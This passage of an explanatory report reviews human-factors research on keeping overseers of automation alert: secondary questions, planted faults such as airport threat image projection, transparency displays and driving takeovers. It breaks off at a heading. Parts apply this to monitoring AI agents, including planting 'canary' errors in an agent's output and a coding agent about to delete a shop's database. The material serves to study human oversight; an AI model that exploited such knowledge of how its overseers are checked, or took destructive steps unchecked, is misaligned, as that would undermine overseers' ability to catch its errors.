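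How often people should get a task depends on how much effort it takes. Eight short questions in 45 minutes were enough to improve detection, and one voice task every 15 minutes improved truck driving. Clicking on each arriving aircraft can be required much more often because it takes only a moment and involves nothing to remember. The Delft questions came every 100 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds, so a participant who used all the available time would have spent nearly a third of the watch answering them. None of these experiments varied only the interval, so they don't show which interval is best.

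The task should also avoid using the sense that the overseer needs most. A spoken question suits someone watching a road. It would suit a controller less well if pilots were calling on the radio, since the controller would have to listen to both. A visual task can work if it draws the overseer's eyes to what they have to monitor, as clicking on new aircraft does.

How relevant the questions should be depends on what the overseer has to do. If they only have to notice something obvious, such as a car on the wrong side of the road, an unrelated question may be enough to restore their attention. If they have to understand a complicated process and then run it, unrelated questions can't give them the knowledge they need. Questions about the situation might, but they should cover things that would affect the person's decisions after taking over from the AI, not just the same general subject. Knowing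 the speed limit, for example, doesn't make a driver better prepared for an oncoming car.

Relevant questions can be marked right or wrong only if the system has the correct answers. In the Delft experiment, the answers were known because the researchers had scripted the traffic in advance. In real operations, the questions and answers would have to come from the system's own data. If the radar had lost an aircraft, no question would be about that aircraft, and a controller who had spotted the problem might have a correct answer marked wrong. Questions can therefore keep people familiar with the parts of the process that the system tracks correctly, but they may draw attention away from the other parts.

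The last condition is that the task shouldn't coincide with a critical event. Experimenters can arrange this because they know when each hazard will occur. A real system can hold back its questions only when it detects a problem, so they may still coincide with the undetected problems that the overseer is partly there to catch.

Suppose that each question occupies a driver for ten seconds and that the driver misses half of the hazards during that time, roughly the drop Casner and Schooler found when pilots were busy with other duties. With eight questions in 45 minutes, about 3% of hazards would coincide with a question. The 98.0% detection rate would fall to about 96.5%, still above the 94.5% without questions. With a question every 100 seconds, 10% of hazards would coincide with one, and detection would fall to about 93%. The questions would then do more harm than good, unless asking more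 often also made people more attentive between questions.

The overlap matters much less when the process can wait. A coding agent that is about to delete the old database could pause and ask the developer whether the shop could still be restored afterwards. The developer could then take a minute to find out while the agent waits.

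## Do planted faults keep overseers alert?

A designer can add more of the faults that the overseer is there to find, instead of giving the overseer a different task. According to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*, Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Many airports now do this by showing screeners images of bombs and guns that aren't really in the passengers' bags.

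### Why do people miss rare faults?

People often miss rare things even when looking for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. The searchers had to give an answer for every image, so they weren't missing targets because they had left the screen.

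Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. The miss rate also depends on how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

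Signal detection theory can show whether people have become worse at recognising targets or more reluctant to report them. It uses two formulas, for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the person is reluctant to report faults, and a negative c means they report faults readily.

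Take the developer who flagged 80% of a coding agent's faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones, when one step in ten was faulty. Suppose the agent improves until only one step in 100 is faulty, and the developer comes to expect that each step is fine:

| | One step in 10 is faulty | One step in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 10% | 1.7% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.00 |
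| z(F) | −1.28 | −2.12 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Faults missed | 20% | 50% |

The developer can tell faulty steps from sound ones as well as before, but now misses half of the faults instead of a fifth.

This shift can be reasonable. Of 1,000 steps from the improved agent, ten are faulty. With the old criterion, the developer would miss two of them and raise 99 false alarms. With the new one, the developer would miss five and raise about 17 false alarms. The change is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. It makes sense for spelling mistakes in comments, but not for errors that could destroy a shop's order records.

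*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and also found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting them became stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. The average is probably somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also larger when people received feedback after every image, perhaps because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

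When targets are rare, people may also stop searching before they have looked at the target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes another explanation for the misses, that searchers mentally disengage more often.

If people miss faults because their minds wander, a planted fault should bring their attention back and help them catch faults of every kind. If they miss a kind of fault because they have stopped expecting it, planting one should mainly help them catch others of that kind.

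### Threats that exist only on the screen

The airport system, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works at a European airport. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the artificial item removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. The system also gives feedback when a screener misses an artificial item.

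Airports use the results to measure how well each screener detects threats. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues tested this use with about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items, and those who scored better on planted images caught more. For a screener with an average chance of passing a covert test, a planted-image score one standard deviation higher corresponds to about an 85% chance of passing.

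The scores are much less precise for individuals. It took about 100 planted images per screener for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. Experts recommend at least 80% when a score affects someone's job. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per half-year. In the last half-year of the study, 82% of screeners saw too few images to meet that standard.

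Planted faults may be a good way to measure overseers' alertness without improving it. Screeners' average score on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many stayed in use for a long time.

There is less public evidence about whether planted threats help screeners find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted the system had higher detection rates than airports that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But comparing airports can't easily separate the effect of the planted threats from that of the extra feedback, training and supervision that come with them. The performance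 data are also classified, so outsiders can't easily check them.

### What do planted targets improve?

Laboratory experiments test this more directly. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. Among these, they inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and people received feedback. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare than when they were frequent, but that they also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with a target from images without one, therefore stayed about the same.

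Wolfe later tried a similar method with newly trained airport screeners, who searched five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity also improved this time, but that the effect of a set with many threats tends to wear off within a few dozen images.

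Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets throughout the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar L shapes, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the other Ts. Spreading these displays out worked about as well as putting them in a single block.

In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more students improved at finding it.

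Alertness alone doesn't easily explain this, because an alert person should find both letters more easily. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested another explanation. When most of the planted targets were Ts, for example, people looked first at shapes that resembled a T. People found 75.6% of all targets with planting and 68.0% without it. When a display had no target, they inspected about the same number of shapes before giving up, with or without planting, so they were looking in better places rather than searching more thoroughly.

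In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped people find the more frequently planted letter even without feedback on their performance. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting mainly makes people expect that target more often. The feedback group was more accurate overall, which the researchers attribute partly to motivation. However, its advantage wasn't reliably larger in the part of the experiment where it received feedback, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

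Becker and colleagues also suggest that planting faults improves sensitivity, because false alarms didn't increase. This is hard to establish when false alarms are so rare. If people start with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a change in criterion alone could raise hits from 68% to 76% while raising false alarms only to about 1.8%. An experiment could easily miss such a small increase.

### When faults are hard to recognise

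False alarms are a greater problem when sound work looks much like faulty work. Chen and Howe tested whether planted tumours could replace the second radiologist in breast screening. Usually, two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person examined each image, and the time saved was spent on images with planted tumours, which raised the share of images containing a tumour, real or planted, from 4% to 44%.

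In an experiment with blurred discs that looked somewhat like tumours, planting targets probably increased hits, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. The experiment used students and only seven pairs of initial observers. It compared planting with a second reader, not with a single reader who had no planted targets, so it can't show that planting is useless for someone who works alone.

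Designers should record false alarms. A false alarm can lead to a hand search at an airport, or to further tests for a healthy patient in breast screening. A developer who becomes too quick to report faults will keep stopping an agent that is doing nothing wrong.

### Failures during training

A trainer can also expose people to failures before they start overseeing a system. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others only learned that it could be wrong.

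The researchers worked out which readings participants needed to check to verify each diagnosis, then recorded which ones each participant looked at. This let them measure complacency in the strict sense. Participants in both groups checked too little, but those who had experienced failures checked more.

The training did not reliably prevent commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, some participants still accepted it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. More checking should make these errors less likely, but a person can check several readings and still overlook the one that contradicts the diagnosis. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the training.

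Trainers may need to expose overseers to planted faults repeatedly. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation of camera surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours. One of the university's researchers suggested that guards could learn to spot rare events through repetition, as adults learn vocabulary.

Failures staged in training can't damage a live system or be confused with real ones. However, they can't show whether an overseer is paying attention today, and the lesson may fade over months of smooth operation.

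### Do people notice that the faults are fake?

An overseer who can recognise a planted fault by its appearance may learn to look for signs of planting instead of signs of danger. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial. For example, a bomb might lie at a different angle from everything else in the tray, or appear to pass through the heel of a shoe.

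Planted threats were easier to find when they appeared at odd angles, but not when they appeared in impossible positions. Without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of them instead of 11.7%. The threats' artificial appearance therefore explains very little of the screeners' success in finding them.

A larger problem is that the system puts many threats in bags that are easy to search. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so scores on planted threats overstate how well screeners would find real ones.

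Planting may also teach people that a suspicious object is usually a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through threat image projection may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted item. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners keep expecting threats that the software didn't insert.

Planting faults seems to work even when people know about it. Chen and Howe told participants that they were adding targets to make targets seem more common, and the participants still became more willing to report one. An employer can therefore tell overseers that some faults are planted, which should reduce mistrust, as long as nobody reveals which ones until the overseer has answered.

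### Planting errors in an AI agent's work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents as one of many ways to support overseers. If an overseer misses a canary, the employer could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. The paper argues for this method but doesn't test it. A later section discusses Anthropic's test of users with dangerous commands, along with approval prompts.

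The letter experiments suggest that the choice of errors would matter a lot. If every planted error is a deleted test, a developer may get better at noticing deleted tests but no better at noticing a wrong currency conversion. An employer would need to plant many kinds of error, including work the agent left out, which overseers tend to overlook. But a coding agent can fail in more ways than anyone can list, and planted errors can't easily prepare people for failures nobody has foreseen.

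A single missed error is also weak evidence that someone needs a break. Suppose a developer catches 90% of planted errors when alert and 60% when tired, and is tired a fifth of the time. After one miss, the chance that the developer is tired is 50%. After two misses in a row, it is 80%. One miss may be enough reason to offer a break, since a break takes little time. Retraining requires much stronger evidence. A developer who sees one planted error a day would take more than three months to see 100, the number that gave only moderate reliability at the airport.

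Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. A developer whose pay depends on catching planted errors has a reason to look for those in particular and to flag anything doubtful. Using the results only to schedule breaks would reduce this pressure, provided the employer kept to that limit.

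Planting errors in live work can also do damage. A planted bomb is harmless because it exists only in the X-ray image, but a planted bug in a shop's code could reach customers if the developer misses it, and another agent might build on it before anyone removes it. It would be safer to put the error only in the copy that the developer reviews and to reveal it before the developer's approval takes effect.

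Even then, the developer's response could cause harm. A developer who sees a planted error during the database move might stop the agent with half the orders copied. Planted errors are therefore better suited to a review of finished work, or to a point where the agent has already paused, than to a process that is dangerous to interrupt.

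## Which displays keep the overseer's knowledge of the system up to date?

Questions, extra tasks and planted faults may get overseers to look more carefully, but that doesn't help if the screen leaves out the information they need. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes an extreme case, the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. Pilots had no way to see what MCAS was doing, and the flight manual didn't mention it. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots struggled to counteract software they couldn't understand.

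Some automation can safely run without showing people what it is doing. Electronic stability control corrects a skidding car without notifying the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers never have to take over from it, so they would gain little from knowing why it acts. Boeing had assumed that it could also safely hide MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, from pilots.

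### What can a display add?

A display can support each level of situation awareness with different information. The examples are of information about MCAS that a cockpit display might have shown pilots.

| Content | Level it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and mode | Perception | Automatic trim is on and is pushing the nose down |
| Reasons for actions | Comprehension | A sensor reports that the nose is too high |
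| Planned next steps | Projection | The system will push again if the reading stays high |
| Confidence and approaching limits | Comprehension and projection | The angle sensors disagree, so the reading may be wrong |

Many designers follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. At the model's first level of transparency, a display shows the system's goals. The second level adds the system's reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes the system predicts. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers sometimes put the same information at different levels, so two experiments on "level 3 transparency" may have tested quite different displays.

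### The same recommendation on two displays

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. In an invented example of such a mission, arrival time counts for 80% of the decision, and fuel use and the risk of discovery count for 10% each. A drone would take 12 minutes and a boat 15. The map shows rain on the drone's route, which adds six minutes, so the boat is the better choice. The software doesn't account for the rain and recommends the drone.

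| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Send the drone | Send the drone |
| Priorities | Arrival time has the largest row in the table | The same |
| Comparison | None | The drone is marked "better" on arrival time |
| Calculation | None | Bars show 12 minutes for the drone and 15 for the boat, with no rain symbol above the drone's bar |
| How to catch the error | Work out both arrival times from the map | Notice that the rain on the map is missing from the graph |

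The second display makes the error much quicker to find, but only if the student compares the graph with the map. The graph alone shows a coherent argument for the wrong vehicle. Students also couldn't simply reject every recommendation that contained an error, because in some missions the error didn't change which vehicle was best.

### Do people judge the advice better?

Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with each display and had up to 25 seconds per decision. About half also saw a label showing how confident the software was. The table gives the benefit of the more transparent display as Cohen's d, the difference between means measured in standard deviations.

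| Measure | Without confidence labels | With confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Sensitivity (telling correct advice from wrong) | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Speed of correct decisions | 0.42 | Not significant |
| Lower self-rated workload | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The students made better decisions overall, but they were no better at catching the software's mistakes, which is the main reason to have an overseer. Their higher sensitivity came from accepting more of the good advice.

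Tatasciore and colleagues also report that the transparent display biased students towards agreeing with the software. In this experiment, that bias is largely the same improvement measured another way. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong advice with either of two displays, but accept 80% of correct advice with the first and 88% with the second. Sensitivity is then higher with the second display (1.43 rather than 1.09), and the criterion for agreeing is lower (−0.46 rather than −0.29). The lower criterion counts as a stronger bias towards agreeing, even though people follow no more wrong advice.

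The confidence labels brought no overall benefit. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. Students followed the advice less often when confidence was lower, whether it was right or wrong, and became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who can't check the advice does better to follow it at either confidence level, since 60% is still better than chance, so the label is useful only if it leads people to check more carefully.

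In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who could see an adviser's changing confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Many did, and so also rejected it when it was right.

People can also learn how a system reasons before they start using it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants a simulated ship-collision task and told them beforehand which features of the situation an imperfect aid considered. Participants followed the aid's advice more and performed better.

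### Does awareness improve?

Tatasciore and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some of those nine found better awareness and others found no effect.

The results disagree partly because they come from different measures of awareness. In one experiment on planning helicopter and drone missions, awareness improved on SAGAT, which tests what people know and is the better evidence, but not on SART, which asks them to rate their own awareness.

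The benefits also depended on the overseer's job:

- **Judging proposals (six experiments).** People generally made better decisions without a higher workload, but only one experiment measured awareness.
- **Supervising and stepping in (five publications).** Awareness and performance tended to improve, and workload tended to fall.
- **Only monitoring (six experiments).** The results showed no clear pattern, and hardly any of the experiments measured performance.

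Most of the experiments used people who were not experts in the task. In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and from running aground (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without raising their workload. This is encouraging for ships, where an overseer often has minutes to read a display, but it doesn't show that a driver could use such a display in a few seconds.

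Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The displays differ widely, so they may still help in some jobs and not in others.

### What happens when something fails?

In 12 of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people only judged proposals or monitored the system, so those studies provide little evidence about taking over from it. The closest evidence comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019).

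The first two experiments concerned small automatic devices throughout the plant, such as controllers that regulate pressure and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The more transparent displays placed information about each device's activity beside the equipment it controlled, and the second experiment added spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, with these displays operators responded faster to problems in the plant, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Operators' ratings of their own awareness improved only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

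The third experiment was the study described earlier in which automation started up the whole plant. Separate screens listed the automation's past and current actions, its next steps and any alerts. Awareness, workload and overall performance did not improve. Operators noticed fewer plant deviations and checked less of the information about the plant.

Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying transparency to automation that acts like an agent. The separate screens may also have been the problem, because operators had to watch the automation and the plant in different places. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and how the information was displayed, so we can't tell which mattered. It also varied staffing and scenario complexity, which makes a small benefit harder to detect.

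### Catching up after an interruption

An overseer who has been away needs to know what changed in the meantime. Smallman and St. John (2005) point out in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* that most displays show only the current situation. A returning operator may see six-metre waves without realising that they were three metres high ten minutes ago.

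van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tested a tool for this problem on a simulated ship. The automation, called dynamic positioning, uses thrusters to hold a vessel in place, for example above an oil well. Two experienced operators told the researchers that they look for failures by watching for changes in the readings.

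The participants were 22 students who had never done the job. They learned to monitor nine readings, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the target position. Each student completed 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half, an unrelated task distracted them for the last two minutes, while some readings rose, fell or froze. An alarm then sounded, and they had to assess the situation and choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. The right choice depended on how many readings were abnormal or beyond their limits, and they could consult the rules throughout.

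In half of the scenarios, an arrow appeared and stayed beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly. The person still had to decide whether the change was a problem.

| | Interrupted, no arrows | Interrupted, arrows | Uninterrupted, no arrows | Uninterrupted, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 58% | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| Time to a correct response | 26.4 s | 23.9 s | 14.6 s | about 14.8 s |
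| Self-rated effort, out of 150 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| Self-rated awareness, out of 100 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

After an interruption, the arrows made students about as accurate as they were without one and substantially reduced their effort. The gain in speed is less certain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

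The awareness scores came from SART, which subtracts how demanding people found the task, so the score rises when a task feels easier, even if understanding doesn't. But students also rated their understanding higher with the arrows, so the gain didn't come only from the task feeling easier.

Even with arrows, interrupted students took nine seconds longer to respond than uninterrupted students without them. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that people returning to a task first have to remember what they were doing and then find out what has changed. The arrows help only with the second step. A note of what the overseer was checking before the interruption might help with the first.

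Students who hadn't been interrupted gained nothing from the arrows, and some found them distracting. The paper concludes that the arrows raised workload for these students, but the difference was only three points out of 150 and the paper reports no statistical test of it. Its closing section says that interrupted students found the work harder with arrows, which contradicts its results.

An arrow shows that a value has changed, whether or not the value is dangerous. In one scenario, the wave height and the ship's roll were already beyond their limits but had not changed, so neither had an arrow. The right response was to detach, but the only arrow was beside the ship's distance from its target position. Someone who checked only the arrows would have missed the two most serious problems.

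The experiment also tested only how people decided what to do, not how they steered the ship, after a short absence and with nine readings to check. After several hours away, an operator might find an arrow beside almost every reading and need to know the order of events. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) compared a table of past changes with a display of how events unfold over time, and *Assisting interruption recovery in supervisory control of multiple UAVS* proposes letting drone operators replay what they missed.

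### Does more information overload people?

A display that adds enough work could reduce the awareness it is supposed to improve. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating uncrewed vehicles.

But transparent displays don't usually seem to add much work. Only two of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found a higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, which may only mean they were reading it. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, perhaps because there was more text to read.

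The amount of information probably matters less than whether it saves the overseer work. The graph in the vehicle task saved students some arithmetic, and their workload fell slightly. The separate screens in the nuclear plant gave operators something else to watch. Information that is useful only after an absence, such as the arrows, could appear when the overseer returns and disappear once they have caught up.

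### Does it persuade without informing?

An explanation can make a system seem more trustworthy whether or not its advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the transparent display raised students' trust and their acceptance of the advice, but they followed no more of the wrong advice than before. If the display had only been more persuasive, they would have followed more wrong advice too, so it must have given them useful information.

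Other experiments with similar tasks are less reassuring. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency made people worse at telling wrong advice from correct advice, and they rejected less of the wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the software was before each block of missions. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Participants may not have examined the explanations closely once they expected the advice to be right.

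If so, a transparent display helps least with systems whose errors people are least likely to expect. Designers should therefore measure how often people reject wrong advice, because overall accuracy can improve even when people catch none of the serious mistakes.

### When is a display enough?

A display is most likely to be enough when the overseer is already looking at it, has a decision to make and has time to read it. The students choosing vehicles and the nuclear operators dealing with faulty equipment met these conditions. So did the students returning to the ship, because an alarm had called them back.

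During a long watch with nothing to decide, an overseer may not read even a good display. The overseer then needs a task that requires using it, such as predicting the system's next step before the display shows it, or answering a question about why the system changed course. Such tasks should also counter the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for poor comprehension. None of the experiments in this section compared just reading a display with using it for a task, so the extra benefit is plausible but untested.

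A display can miss the same things as the system it describes, so the overseer also has to check it against other sources. If the software misses the rain, the graph omits it too. A display that relied only on the faulty sensor would have given pilots a clear but wrong reason why MCAS was lowering the nose. They would have had to check the sensor's angle reading against another instrument to discover the error.

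## What happens when control must be taken back at short notice?

Checking one instrument against another takes time, and the driver of an automated car may have only a few seconds to take over. Researchers have studied takeovers more often in driving than in other kinds of oversight, mostly in simulators.

### Does the driver have to watch?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Two of them rely on a person to take over:

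- **Level 2.** The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when necessary, even if the car gives no warning.
- **Level 3.** The car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may read or watch a film. The driver has to take over after a takeover request.

A driver using Level 2 automation has to notice the danger, whereas at Level 3 the driver only has to notice the system's request to take over. Watching the road doesn't keep people as ready as driving does. In a simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers using Level 2 automation reacted to hazards later and came closer to a collision than when they drove manually.

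Level 3 drivers don't have to watch for hazards, but they may know nothing about the traffic around them when the request comes.

### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the car beeps and asks them to take over, because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. The driver has to go through several steps:

| Step | What the driver does | Approximate time after the request |
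|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Looks up from the tablet | 0.5 s |
| Get ready | Puts their hands on the wheel | 1.5 s |
| Look around | Checks a mirror | 3 s |
| Understand the scene | Works out where the other cars are and how fast they are going | 7 s to more than 20 s |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Depends on the traffic |
| Act | Brakes or steers | 3 s |
| Stabilise | Gets back to steady driving | 20 to 40 s |

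These times come from different experiments, most of them described in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020). The time for acting comes from a review of 25 studies, which found an average of 2.96 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) cites this review.

When drivers must take back control suddenly, they rarely have trouble getting their hands back on the wheel, but they often act before they have understood the scene. In one experiment, a harder activity beforehand made people drive worse after the takeover but didn't delay them in grasping the wheel, so a fast response is weak evidence of a good takeover.

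Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested a takeover that required a difficult decision. They analysed data from 113 people who read text on a side screen while a simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary one, eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane. Both were visible in the mirror at the time of the takeover request, but three seconds later the first was in the blind spot. A driver who looked only at the obstacle could easily swerve in front of a car they hadn't seen. In the earlier study that introduced this scenario, 59% of drivers hit another vehicle.

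People with better spatial working memory, the ability to keep positions in mind for a short time, were more likely to avoid a collision, as were people who drove more each year. People who were better at suppressing distractions were more likely to crash, possibly because they had shut out the road while reading. The best model predicted the outcome correctly for about 71% of people. If collisions were as common as in the earlier study, always predicting a collision would be right 59% of the time, so the model would be only modestly better.

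### How far does the car travel?

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the collision that will happen if nobody acts. To convert it into distance, divide the speed in km/h by 3.6 to get metres per second, then multiply by the number of seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres every second:

| Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 92 m |
| 5 s | 153 m |
| 7 s | 214 m |
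| 10 s | 306 m |
| 20 s | 611 m |

The driver can't spend the whole time budget thinking, because the car also needs room to stop. If the time budget is T, the speed is v and the car slows at a constant rate a, the driver has to start braking within

T − v / (2a)

seconds. On a dry road, a car might slow by 8 metres per second every second. With a time budget of five seconds at 110 km/h, the driver then has 3.1 seconds to start braking, barely more than the average takeover time. On a wet road where the car slows half as quickly, the driver has only 1.2 seconds. Changing lanes may need less room, but the driver has to know that the next lane is clear.

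In published experiments, about 70% of time budgets are between five and seven seconds. Lu describes several experiments that compared budgets. In one, almost every driver crashed when given two seconds. In another, drivers braked and steered more abruptly with five seconds than with seven. In a third, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they were driving themselves.

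Schnebelen and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses of what else affects takeovers. People take over sooner when the situation is urgent, when they aren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they have taken over before. They take over better when they have plenty of time, no traffic around them and some training. Age explains little of the difference between people. Experienced drivers take over better than novices, but no sooner.

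Findings conflict on which kind of signal is best. Schnebelen and colleagues report that visual requests led to faster takeovers, but Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded faster to sound and vibration. Sound and vibration seem safer for a driver looking at a tablet.

### How long does it take to understand the traffic?

Lu measured how quickly people build up awareness of a traffic scene. Thirty-four licensed drivers watched animated videos of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with working mirrors and four or six other cars. Each person saw 24 videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, they placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

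People reproduced the number and positions of the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. They looked at the mirrors less often as a video went on, perhaps because they first worked out the overall layout and then followed individual cars.

A real driver might need longer than these participants, who had no tablet to put down, knew what they would have to report and could look at the road from the first moment. But the other cars' speeds differed from their own by at most 9 km/h, which is hard to see. A driver would notice a car much sooner if it were approaching 50 km/h faster, and doesn't need to know the speed of every vehicle to stop safely behind a lorry.

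In a similar experiment, Lu asked 32 people after each video whether they would brake, steer left, steer right or leave the car in control. When a car ahead was slowing to a stop, people chose correctly only 75% of the time, even after watching for nine seconds. In the one-second videos, the slowing car also kept people from checking the rear-view mirror, which they would need to do before changing lanes.

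### Asking the driver to look before a takeover

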